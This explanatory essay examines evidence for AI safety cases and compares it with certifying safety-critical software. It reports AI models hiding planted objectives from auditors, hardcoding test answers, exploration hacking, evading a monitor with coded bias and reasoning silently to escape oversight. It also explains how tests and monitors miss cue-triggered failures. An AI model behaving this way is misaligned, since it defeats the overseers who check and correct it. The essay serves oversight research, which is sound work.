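The best repair is to grade real use instead of trying to imitate it. After the agent has sent its messages, the company draws some at random for a person to grade. The draw doesn't depend on anything the agent did or saw, so graded and ungraded messages are exchangeable, whether a leak comes from a quirk or a strategy. The agent can't tell in advance which messages will be graded, so the company no longer needs a realistic test.

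If the company grades a random sample of 3,000 of the email agent's 73,000 messages a year and finds no leaks, it can be 95% confident that at most 71 of the year's messages leaked. This bound needs no transport assumption, because the sample comes from the same messages the claim is about.

However, the company has to sample at random from all the messages it wants the result to cover, without letting the agent tell which ones it chose. If it is allowed to read mail only from departments that have agreed, the result covers only those departments. If it chooses the sample beforehand, and the chosen messages take longer to send or leave an entry in a log that the agent can read, the agent again has a cue about which messages will be checked.

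A more serious limitation is that, as with any monitoring of real use, leaks are counted only after the harm is done. Each leak has only a 4% chance of being in the sample, so on average the company misses about 24 leaks before it finds one. The risk of detection may discourage a model from leaking many small things, because it could lose its chance to continue, but it does much less to discourage a single act that achieves everything the model is after. The company could choose the sample before sending the messages and hold the chosen ones until someone has graded them, but this would stop only 4% of leaks.

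A random sample also cannot contain a cue that hasn't occurred yet. Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other manufacturers' ink cartridges during testing and later began to reject them. HP had programmed the change to take effect several months after a software update. Random checks in the first month would have found nothing, however many printers they covered. A year of clean samples from the email agent likewise gives no direct evidence about what it will do when the company merges with another or gives the agent access to the payroll. The company has to keep sampling, and each new period needs its own count. Before release there is no real-world use to sample, so the decision to release the agent has to rest on other evidence.

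### When every copy fails at once

Developers usually run many copies of one model. Because the copies share weights, a test of one is evidence about all of them, and a cue that makes one copy fail will probably make every other copy that encounters it fail too. If the model is pursuing a strategy, the copies can act together without communicating, because each responds to the same cue in the same way.

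Suppose 1,000 offices use the email agent and together send 200,000 messages a day. If each message independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking, about 20 will leak each day. A model that leaks every message on one day in 10,000, and none on other days, has the same average failure rate. It would typically run for years without a leak and then leak 200,000 messages in a day, which a company staffed to handle 20 leaks a day could not cope with.

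Tests can easily miss this kind of failure. One office takes 150 days to produce 30,000 messages. If none of them leaks and failures are independent, the company can put the failure rate below one in 10,000. But if some days are bad for every message, the company has just 150 clean days, and can conclude only that bad days are rarer than about one in 50, or seven a year. Running the agent in all 1,000 offices would produce 30,000 messages in a few hours, but would test only one day.

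Adding another copy of the model as a monitor gives little protection, because the cue that makes the agent leak may also make the monitor miss the leak. A monitor built on a different model is less likely to fail at the same moment, although models with similar training may share some weaknesses. The company can also introduce each update in a few offices first, which limits the damage from cues that arrive with the update. This doesn't help with cues such as a date or a major news story, which reach every office at once.

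## How does it compare with evidence from inside the model or from its training?

Suppose the company most fears that the email agent will send the whole customer database to a competitor. If one message in ten million would trigger this, 3,000 clean tests give almost no information about the risk, and the tests may not contain the cue that sets it off. Researchers can gather two other kinds of evidence without waiting for the failure. Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and activations to work out how it produces its answers. Others argue from training that if a developer rewarded only honest behaviour, and the training worked, the model should be honest.

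| | Sampling | Interpretability | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim it can support | The failure rate is below a limit on the tested distribution | The model has, or lacks, a certain objective or mechanism | Training pushed the model towards safe behaviour |
| Access needed | Inputs and outputs | Weights and activations | Rewards, training data and often control of later retraining |
| Main assumption | Test cases are exchangeable with real ones | The method would recognise the mechanism if it were there | The model learned what the training rewarded, and keeps to it in use |
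| How it fails | The harm depends on a cue or condition absent from the tests | The mechanism differs from the examples used to develop the method | The model learned something else that earned the same reward |
| Does it yield a number? | Yes, an upper bound with a stated confidence | Sometimes: a hit rate, an estimate or, for tiny models, a proved bound | So far only in theory |

### Audits for hidden objectives

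In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to earn reward in ways its designers didn't intend and to conceal that objective. They then asked four teams to find the objective without telling them what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded. With only four teams, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower limit of 25% on the success rate at 95% confidence. All four teams examined the same model, so the result is little evidence about audits of other models.

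People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues automated it. In each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, they planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They did this with either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

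With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many openings of plain text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to activations. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger secrecy training. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

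An investigator can also have internal evidence and not understand it. One model gave fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can name, showed features for the format of programming contests. The agent investigating the model then asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how a tool is set up for an agent matters as much as the underlying technique, though they say this may change as agents become more capable.

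The zero-failure bound applies to these success rates too. Even if an auditor had found the behaviour in all 56 models, it could claim, at 95% confidence, only that it misses at most 5.2% of such models. This limit holds only if the 56 results are independent. If success depends mainly on the behaviour, there are effectively only 14 independent cases, and the limit rises to 19%. The success rate also doesn't count wrong guesses. In a real audit, nobody knows which of the ten guesses is right, or whether the model has a hidden objective at all.

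Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activations, whereas an objective that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such trace.

### Detectors without trustworthy examples

A deception detector would monitor the email agent during use. It is usually a probe that reads the agent's activations and raises an alarm if the agent seems to be deceiving somebody. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet measure how reliable such a detector is, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The deception that matters most is strategic, meaning that the model systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

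Some apparent deception is only a reflex. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, but the model probably just reacts to the name and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. To find out, someone would have to see how it behaves when its owner is clearly sceptical.

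A model that lies in a test may also be playing a role. One standard test casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether classified documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, even describing its own posture. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

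A prompt can change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini was very hard to convince otherwise. If the prompt did change Gemini's belief, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake, not a lie.

The company could still calibrate a detector on planted cases. Suppose that for 199 test messages it instructs the agent to leak data and hide the leak, then sets the alarm threshold at the 10th smallest score. The detector then misses at most 5% of new planted cases on average. This figure applies to natural deception only if planted and natural cases are exchangeable. If half of the natural cases produce the same activations as the planted ones and the other half produce nothing the probe can recognise, the detector misses 52.5% of natural cases. More planted cases would not correct this. Srivastava's correction for a probe's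 errors has the same weakness, because it requires knowing the probe's accuracy in a state that the tests never produced.

Natural examples of strategic deception would solve the problem, but the company would need at least 19 for a 5% miss rate on average, and 59, all detected, to claim that rate with 95% confidence. It would presumably not release an agent that had deceived it that often. The company could use examples from other models, but Smith and colleagues warn that a test that works well for one model may not work for another.

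They argue that nobody can currently check whether detectors trained on simple cases will work on strategic deception, not that the detectors will fail. A detector that sometimes works would still be useful, because people can investigate each alarm and may find a real problem. But a safety case would usually cite the absence of alarms, and it is much harder to draw a conclusion from that.

### Proofs from an understanding of the model

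If researchers understood a model completely, they might be able to prove how often it fails. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* with 151 tiny models, each trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all.

The researchers first worked out how the models do it. A model gives each of the four numbers a weight that grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by one. It then mostly copies the number with the most weight. The order hardly matters. A proof can use these facts to avoid checking every input, but it has to use the worst case for every part of the model that the explanation leaves out. The table shows three of the 102 proof strategies that the researchers built, with accuracy averaged over the 151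 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof took about four million times less computation than the first, but its upper bound on the error rate is 4.7%, almost 60 times the true rate of 0.08%. Sampling would give a tighter bound here, though only at a stated confidence level, which the proof doesn't need. A model with a 0.08% error rate would typically make two or three mistakes in 3,000 random tests, and two mistakes give an upper bound of 0.21% at 95% confidence.

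Worst-case assumptions loosen a proof's bound more as models grow. Small unexplained effects in different parts of a network might cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the answer in the wrong direction. Gross and colleagues found that these errors can build up from part to part until the bound is useless. Their proofs also depend on an exact definition of a correct answer and on knowing how often each input occurs, and nobody has either for the email agent.

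According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), compact proofs can also be used to judge explanations. A program takes a model and an explanation of it and computes the highest accuracy it can guarantee. More faithful explanations give tighter guarantees and shorter proofs. This could help someone reviewing a safety case. If a developer claims to understand why its model is safe but can't derive a useful bound for even a small part of the model, the explanation has probably left something out.

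### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Low-probability estimation uses a model's activations to estimate how often the model will produce an output that is too rare to appear in tests. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers (large models have dozens). The methods estimated how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top prediction, for tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

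One group of methods searches for inputs that produce a given token, then corrects the probability estimate for having searched. For the rarest tokens, the search often found nothing and the estimate was zero, which would be a very serious mistake in a safety case. The zero-failure bound avoids this problem because it stays above zero after any number of tests without a failure.

A second method, which Wu and Hilton introduced in 2025, avoids the search. It records the activations that ordinary inputs produce, splits each one into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. A thousand activations yield a million artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token. The calculation assumes the two parts are independent, which they often aren't, and the estimates were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

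Parulekar and Liu's own method works in stages, like Eshra and colleagues', but selects and varies activations instead of prompts. To keep the variations realistic, it fits a bell-shaped curve with fat tails to ordinary activations. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average, but their errors varied more from token to token. Some estimates were far too low because the real activations didn't follow the fitted curve.

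Which method is best depends on how much each kind of error matters. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the method that tends to overestimate did better. Overestimates are normally preferable in a safety case, but a method that usually overestimates doesn't provide an upper bound.

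Checking such a method also takes many tests. The true probabilities in this comparison came from about 4.3 billion random inputs. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times among them on average, so even these reference figures were uncertain by about half. A company checking the method at that level on its own agent would need about as many tests as it would to establish the rate directly, which is 3 billion if none fails. It could instead check more common failures and assume that the method works equally well for rarer ones, but this is the same kind of extrapolation that Jones and colleagues make from their worst test queries.

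Parulekar and Liu say their method is for estimating risk, not certifying safety. It is untested on large models, and its inputs were strings of unrelated tokens. A leak also can't usually be reduced to one token, and some of the activations the method generates may not correspond to any possible text. They also mention work by Wu and colleagues (2026) that estimates the outputs of some networks without sampling, but those networks have random rather than trained weights.

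### What training can show

Debate is a way to train a model on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two copies of the model argue about an answer, a judge decides which one is right, and training rewards the winner. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to base a safety case on this method. Its example is an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, after which developers reset the data centre.

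The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When both play that well, the agent's answers are wrong in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. An error rate of ε isn't enough to cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if the agent holds back during training. For example, it might never try a certain good counterargument, so training can't reinforce that counterargument. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule it out. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training the other. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back.

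The second claim relies on an imaginary debate that covers every argument and counterargument, with a judge for each line of reasoning. That debate would be too large to run. A real debate follows only one line, but if both debaters are good, its result should usually match that of the full debate, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence of which is better. This inference fails if a debater can win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues hope that a newer form of debate makes such arguments lose, but it works only if small changes in the probabilities the debaters assign don't change the result.

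The judges also have to be accurate enough. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but if judges consistently accept a certain kind of false argument, training will reward the agent for using it. Developers could measure this by holding debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. Buhl and colleagues point out that people who judge mathematics well may be worse at judging other questions. The limit ε would therefore rest partly on a sample of debates and on the transport assumption that results from questions people can check carry over to questions they can't.

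For the fourth claim, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before each reset, ε is 0.1%, and successful sabotage takes ten bad actions. The agent then takes one bad action per run on average. If bad actions are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in ten million. But a limit on the average also allows an agent that takes no bad actions in nine runs out of ten and ten in the other. That agent could sabotage a tenth of its runs, so the developer needs evidence about how bad actions cluster as well as how common they are.

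Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument works only when a few errors can't do much damage before the next round of training. If the email agent can lose at most $10 per message and the company retrains it every week, a week's 1,400 messages can lose at most $14,000. But if a single message can leak the whole customer database, retraining comes too late, so the sketch doesn't cover the leak the company fears most unless access controls already prevent it. They also say that even for low stakes the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and that developers need much better ones before relying on it.

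The argument begins before the model is finished and continues while the model is in use. This makes it closer to the lifelong safety case that Feakins and colleagues want than a test at release would be.

Simpler evidence about training can also be useful. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues (2025) with a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. Anyone who had studied the rewards could have predicted that the model would look for a way to favour those nationalities without mentioning them. Similarly, if the email company found that its agent had earned higher ratings for answers that revealed unannounced prices, it would have good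 reason to expect leaks and test for them.

Finding no bad incentive is weaker evidence. Half of the models in AuditBench learned their behaviour from documents that described it, without example conversations or rewards for it at that stage. Inspecting only the rewards would have missed the cause. Even inspecting all the rewards and data doesn't show how the model will behave in situations that training didn't cover.

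### Reasoning that no longer appears on the page

Developers have also relied on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which is a source of evidence between a model's behaviour and its activations. In 2025, Smith and colleagues observed that models still struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing about it, so anyone who read the reasoning might catch the deception.

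This is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

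*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) connects this trend to training. Models that are better at predicting text before any further training are also better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains, and so can training on text written by other models. Wang, Low and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, and describe the ability to monitor them as a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases.

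The change also affects detectors that read activations. When a model writes that it intends to deceive somebody, researchers can label the case with confidence. But if all their labelled cases come from written reasoning, the detector may learn to recognise only words about deception. Its measured hit rate could then be high but not apply to a model that plans silently.

### Using one kind of evidence to support another

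Internal evidence and sampling are most useful together. One of the AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Once testers know a cue, they can include it in their tests and use an exact binomial bound to put an upper limit on the failure rate when the cue is present. These tests check the auditor's explanation, so the company doesn't have to trust it, and the audit itself doesn't have to produce a number.

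Internal evidence can also support the transport assumption. If half of October's topics have disappeared by December, the total variation distance between the two months' messages is far too large to support a low failure rate. But suppose interpretability researchers show that the filter's failures depend only on a message's format. Then if the mix of formats is the same in both months, October's bound still holds in December.

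But the explanation has to be nearly complete. If topic still mattered in 1% of December's messages, the failure rate could be one percentage point higher than in October, an increase ten times the company's limit of one in 1,000. Current interpretability methods aren't that precise for large models. This kind of evidence can make the transport assumption more plausible, but it can't yet bound the assumption's error tightly enough to support so low a limit.

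Buhl and colleagues suggest that several flawed arguments might together make a decent safety case if they are independent. If each of three independent arguments had a one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in 1,000. But a model that can detect when it is being examined might pass the tests, mislead the auditors and underperform during training. If the possibility of such a model accounts for most of the doubt about each argument, the chance that all three are wrong is close to one in ten.

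## How have other industries certified components they could not inspect?

Engineers faced the email company's problem when software began to control aircraft and shut down nuclear reactors. They could read the code but couldn't tell from it how often it would fail. Physical parts wear out at rates engineers can measure, but software fails because of design mistakes, which may stay hidden until an unusual combination of inputs arrives. In the early 1990s, two pairs of researchers worked out the limits of measuring such failures by testing, and industries have responded to those limits in different ways.

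### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for *t* hours without failing. They assumed that failures occur at random at a constant but unknown rate, and started with almost no prior belief about that rate. The chance that the program will run for another *s* hours without failing is then

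*t*/(*t* + *s*)

A program that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. For example, after 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of completing another 1,000 and a 9% chance of completing another 10,000.

The even chance is an average over all the failure rates that could have produced the clean record. A program that fails on average once in 1,000 hours has a 37% chance of passing the test and the same chance of passing it again. For a program that fails three times as often, each chance is 5%. The clean record makes low rates more likely but doesn't rule out higher ones.

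Civil aviation requires catastrophic failures of critical equipment to be rarer than one in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this isn't excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But to have an even chance of running for another billion hours without failure, a program would first need to run for a billion hours, or 114,000 years, without failure. If an assessor wants an even chance of a million hours and will test for only 1,000, they essentially have to start the test already believing the program will last a million hours.

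Littlewood and Strigini then looked for other evidence that could justify such a strong belief. Suppose a development method has produced *n* programs and all of them met the target. If we knew nothing else about the method, the chance that the next program will also meet the target would be (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, so there is still an 8% chance that the next program will miss the target by an unknown amount.

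Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. In one dataset on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one of them, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that it would still be far from enough to support a claimed failure probability of one in a billion.

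### Three programs and a vote

Engineers protect against hardware failures by installing several copies of a part. For software, separate teams can write different versions of a program, and the system can follow the majority. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, examined whether this avoids the need for impossibly long tests in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991; journal version 1993).

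Suppose each of three versions fails on one run in a million, and the system runs them once a second. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about three in a trillion, which gives about one system failure in 100 million hours. A few million test runs of each version would then support a very strong claim. But if all three versions always failed on the same inputs, the system would have a 0.36% chance of failing in any hour, more than 300,000 times the chance if failures were independent.

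Engineers have to measure how often the versions fail together to find out which is closer to the truth. These joint failures must be about as rare as the failures allowed for the whole system, so measuring them takes as long as testing the system directly. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably find no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

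Experiments have found that independent failure is a poor assumption for separately written programs. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams share no mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version independently fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in 10,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in 100 million inputs, but the true rate is one in 100,000.

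Butler and Finelli saw only two options, neither appealing: accepting lower reliability targets or giving up measuring reliability by experiment.

### The argument twenty years later

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their main conclusion still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but once a test is long enough, the main doubt is whether the simulator and the program that grades the results can be trusted. Targets had also become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, had a target failure probability of one in 10 million each time it had to act. For the proposed UK version of the EPR, a newer reactor, it was one in a billion.

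They rejected a common belief that their paper had set a fixed limit for all software, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect about it. They were disappointed that industry had recorded so little of its experience. For example, nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

Some people had used the 1993 argument to defend certification without any failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed. They consider it useful for a calculation to show that there is little reason for confidence in a system before it enters service, because the people deciding whether to use the system need to know.

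### Aircraft software and its record

Aviation sets numerical targets for whole systems but assures software through the rigour of its development. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers must meet more objectives when a failure would have worse consequences. They write down what the software must do, trace each requirement through the design and code, and test the result against the requirements. Meeting the objectives doesn't establish the software's failure rate. The standard gives no guidance on predicting that rate from development data, because the committee that wrote it didn't trust the available methods.

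In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini criticised an earlier version of this approach for requiring a very low failure probability and accepting evidence that couldn't establish it. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), Daniels and Tudor reply that the approach has worked. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote. In nearly 30 years, investigators had not attributed the loss of any aircraft in passenger service to software that was developed to the standard but failed to implement its own requirements correctly.

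This record is impressive, but it excludes failures in which the requirements were wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software followed its requirements when it pushed the aircraft's nose down after a sensor failed. A grader who compared the software's output with its requirements would have passed it. The email company could make the same mistake if its grader checked messages against an incomplete list of confidential topics.

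The record also can't confirm that a particular program meets the numerical target. Showing a failure rate of at most one in a billion per hour with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure. If each of the 27,000 jets flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would take 37 years to accumulate those hours, even if every aircraft carried the program and nobody ever changed it.

This kind of assurance depends on inspection, because engineers trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. An AI developer can copy the careful records and reviews, but nobody can trace a requirement to specific weights in a large language model.

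### Clean records as evidence under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant. Each of its four safety integrity levels limits how often a safety function may fail. An annex lists how much failure-free use is needed to claim each level for existing software. The table shows the annex's figures for 95% confidence.

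| Level | Failure probability per demand must be below | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 300 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 1 in a million | 30 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |

These figures are ten times what the zero-failure bound requires for the limits shown, because each level covers a tenfold range and the annex uses the strictest value in that range.

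The annex is only guidance. Developers normally claim a level for software by using the development methods the standard recommends for that level. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find it odd that the standard sets a reliability target for a safety function but doesn't require anyone to show that the software meets its share of that target. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that users of the standard still couldn't agree on what reliability they could claim after following the recommended methods.

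Ladkin and Littlewood also warn against simply adding up past hours of operation. A clean record supports a statistical claim only under these conditions:

- The software's output depends only on its current input, or the software returns to a known starting state between uses.
- Its probability of failure stays constant.
- Future inputs have the same distribution as past ones.
- Somebody detected and recorded every failure, including any that other failures hid.
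- No overlooked feature of the surroundings affects the result.

They give examples of how easily these conditions fail. Some industrial software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's records would probably leave out maintenance sessions. If the new user's equipment occasionally produced that combination, the software would fail despite its clean record. In another case, a developer assured assessors that its software didn't depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

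Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the past and future distributions must be identical. This is stricter than some claims need. If the total variation distance between the distributions is one in 10,000, the failure probability can rise by at most that much, which may be acceptable if the target is one in 1,000. For a target of one in 100 million, the distance would have to be too small to measure.

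They also discuss a customer who has records of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system. They argue that the claim would hold only if exactly the recorded inputs occurred again. That condition is too strict, because two random samples from the same source can support the same conclusion even if they share no inputs. The customer's difficulty is showing that the old and new inputs come from the same source.

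Daniels and Tudor reject most uses of these statistics for software. They describe a program with a counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next use, and another program that can't handle 29 February. If the second program started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each wouldn't reveal either fault.

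Both sides accept statistical claims for software that has no memory of earlier inputs. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a simple safety interlock, and Ladkin and Littlewood include systems that reset themselves. By this standard, the email company's filter is much better suited to such claims than its agent, because the filter can score each message from the same starting state, while the agent's behaviour may depend on months of stored mail.

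### Five thousand demands on a reactor's software

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a case in which statistical testing was practical. The software was supposed to shut down a nuclear reactor in dangerous conditions, and its design target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The utility company agreed to test it on 5,000 simulated demands and require a correct response to every one. Testing 4,603 demands without a failure would have been enough to show with 99% confidence that the software met the target.

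Several conditions made this possible. The target was modest because the reactor had other protection, including a simple secondary system that didn't use software. If a primary system fails on one demand in 1,000, a secondary system fails on one in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on one demand in 10 million. The utility also had a simulator that everyone accepted as representative, and people could reliably judge whether each response was correct. Real demands were rare, so the system had time to reset between them.

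The regulator licensed the reactor on the basis of qualitative arguments, not this test, which the utility offered as separate evidence. Guidelines for the UK nuclear industry at the time also said that nobody should assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

Littlewood and Wright asked what should happen if the software failed during the test. The developers would have to fix the fault, and the regulator could then require another 4,603 demands without a failure. This rule ignores the failure, although it seems cautious because it gives no credit for earlier successes. If developers could restart the test as often as they liked, even software that never improved would eventually pass.

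They propose counting all the demands, including the failed one, as if the fix had made no difference. One failure raises the total needed for 99% confidence to about 6,635 demands. If the failure came on the 1,000th demand, the software would need another 5,635 failure-free demands. If it came just before the end of the original test, the software would need about 2,000 more.

The rule assumes that the fix hasn't made the software less reliable. This is a much bigger assumption for the email agent, because retraining a language model can change its responses to all kinds of messages, while correcting one line of code may affect only a small part of a program. So the company would need a full new test as well as a record of the old failures.

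### Driving far enough

Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers in the United States. The human rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance, and the result would apply only to the version of the software that drove those miles.

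Developers can learn more quickly from less serious crashes. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, publishes comparisons between its cars and human drivers that include crashes that cause injury or set off an airbag. If a type of crash is 100 times as common as a fatal one, a comparable test takes 2.75 million miles instead of 275 million. But using the result to estimate the rate of fatal crashes requires an assumption about how the two rates are related. A car could avoid most of the collisions that people cause and still have a rare fault that kills. The email company would have the same problem if it used leaks of telephone numbers to predict how often its agent would leak the whole customer database.

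### Starting from a modest belief

A 99% confidence level leaves a 1% doubt, and Littlewood and Wright warn against ignoring it. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 1,000 and says nothing about the other 1%. In the worst case, if the assessor is wrong, the system fails on every demand. Allowing for that 1% chance, the probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as 1.1%, 11 times the assessor's limit. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) studied how to draw cautious conclusions from such partial expert judgments.

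The 1.1% is too pessimistic if the system has already passed a test, because a system that always fails couldn't have passed. Conservative Bayesian inference takes this into account. The assessor states a modest belief before testing, finds the prior that fits this belief and leads to the worst conclusion, and updates that prior on the test results.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, apply this method to software that may have no dangerous faults at all. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance of this, but has no idea how often the software would fail if it did have faults. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst prior puts the other 50% on a single failure probability, *q*. After *n* clean demands, the expected probability of failure on the next one is

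*q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ/(1 + (1 − *q*)ⁿ)

If *q*, the probability that faulty software fails on a given demand, is large, the software would probably have failed the test, and if *q* is tiny, the faults do little harm. The worst value lies in between, and for 1,000 demands without a failure it is about 0.00128. Software with that failure probability has a 28% chance of passing, so a pass reduces the chance that the software has faults from 50% to 22%. Multiplying 22% by 0.00128 gives an expected failure probability of 0.00028, or about one in 3,600. No other belief about how often faulty software fails can give a higher figure.

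The result depends strongly on the initial belief:

| Chance of no faults before testing | Highest expected failure probability after 1,000 clean demands |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 380 |
| 10% | 1 in 910 |
| 50% | 1 in 3,600 |
| 90% | 1 in 25,000 |

An apparently neutral prior would be much less cautious. If the assessor treated all failure probabilities as equally likely for faulty software, the expected failure probability after 1,000 clean demands would be about one in a million. Under that prior, faulty software usually fails very often, so even a short clean test almost rules out faults. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a prior that looks pessimistic before the test can produce an optimistic conclusion afterwards.

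An initial belief that the software may have no faults also improves long-term predictions. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions in 1993, software that had run without failure had an even chance of running as long again without one. With a 50% prior chance of no faults, that chance rises to at least 83%. However long the software runs without failure, the chance that it never fails remains at least 50%. But a single failure proves that the software has faults, and the argument no longer applies.

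Nobody could seriously claim a 50% chance that the email filter will never miss a leak. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest a weaker belief, that the software's failure probability is extremely low but not necessarily zero. Zhao (2016) develops this idea as "quasi-perfection" in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*. If the company could justify a 50% chance that its filter misses at most one leak per 100,000 messages, 1,000 messages without a missed leak would give an expected failure rate of at most 0.00029, almost the same bound as before.

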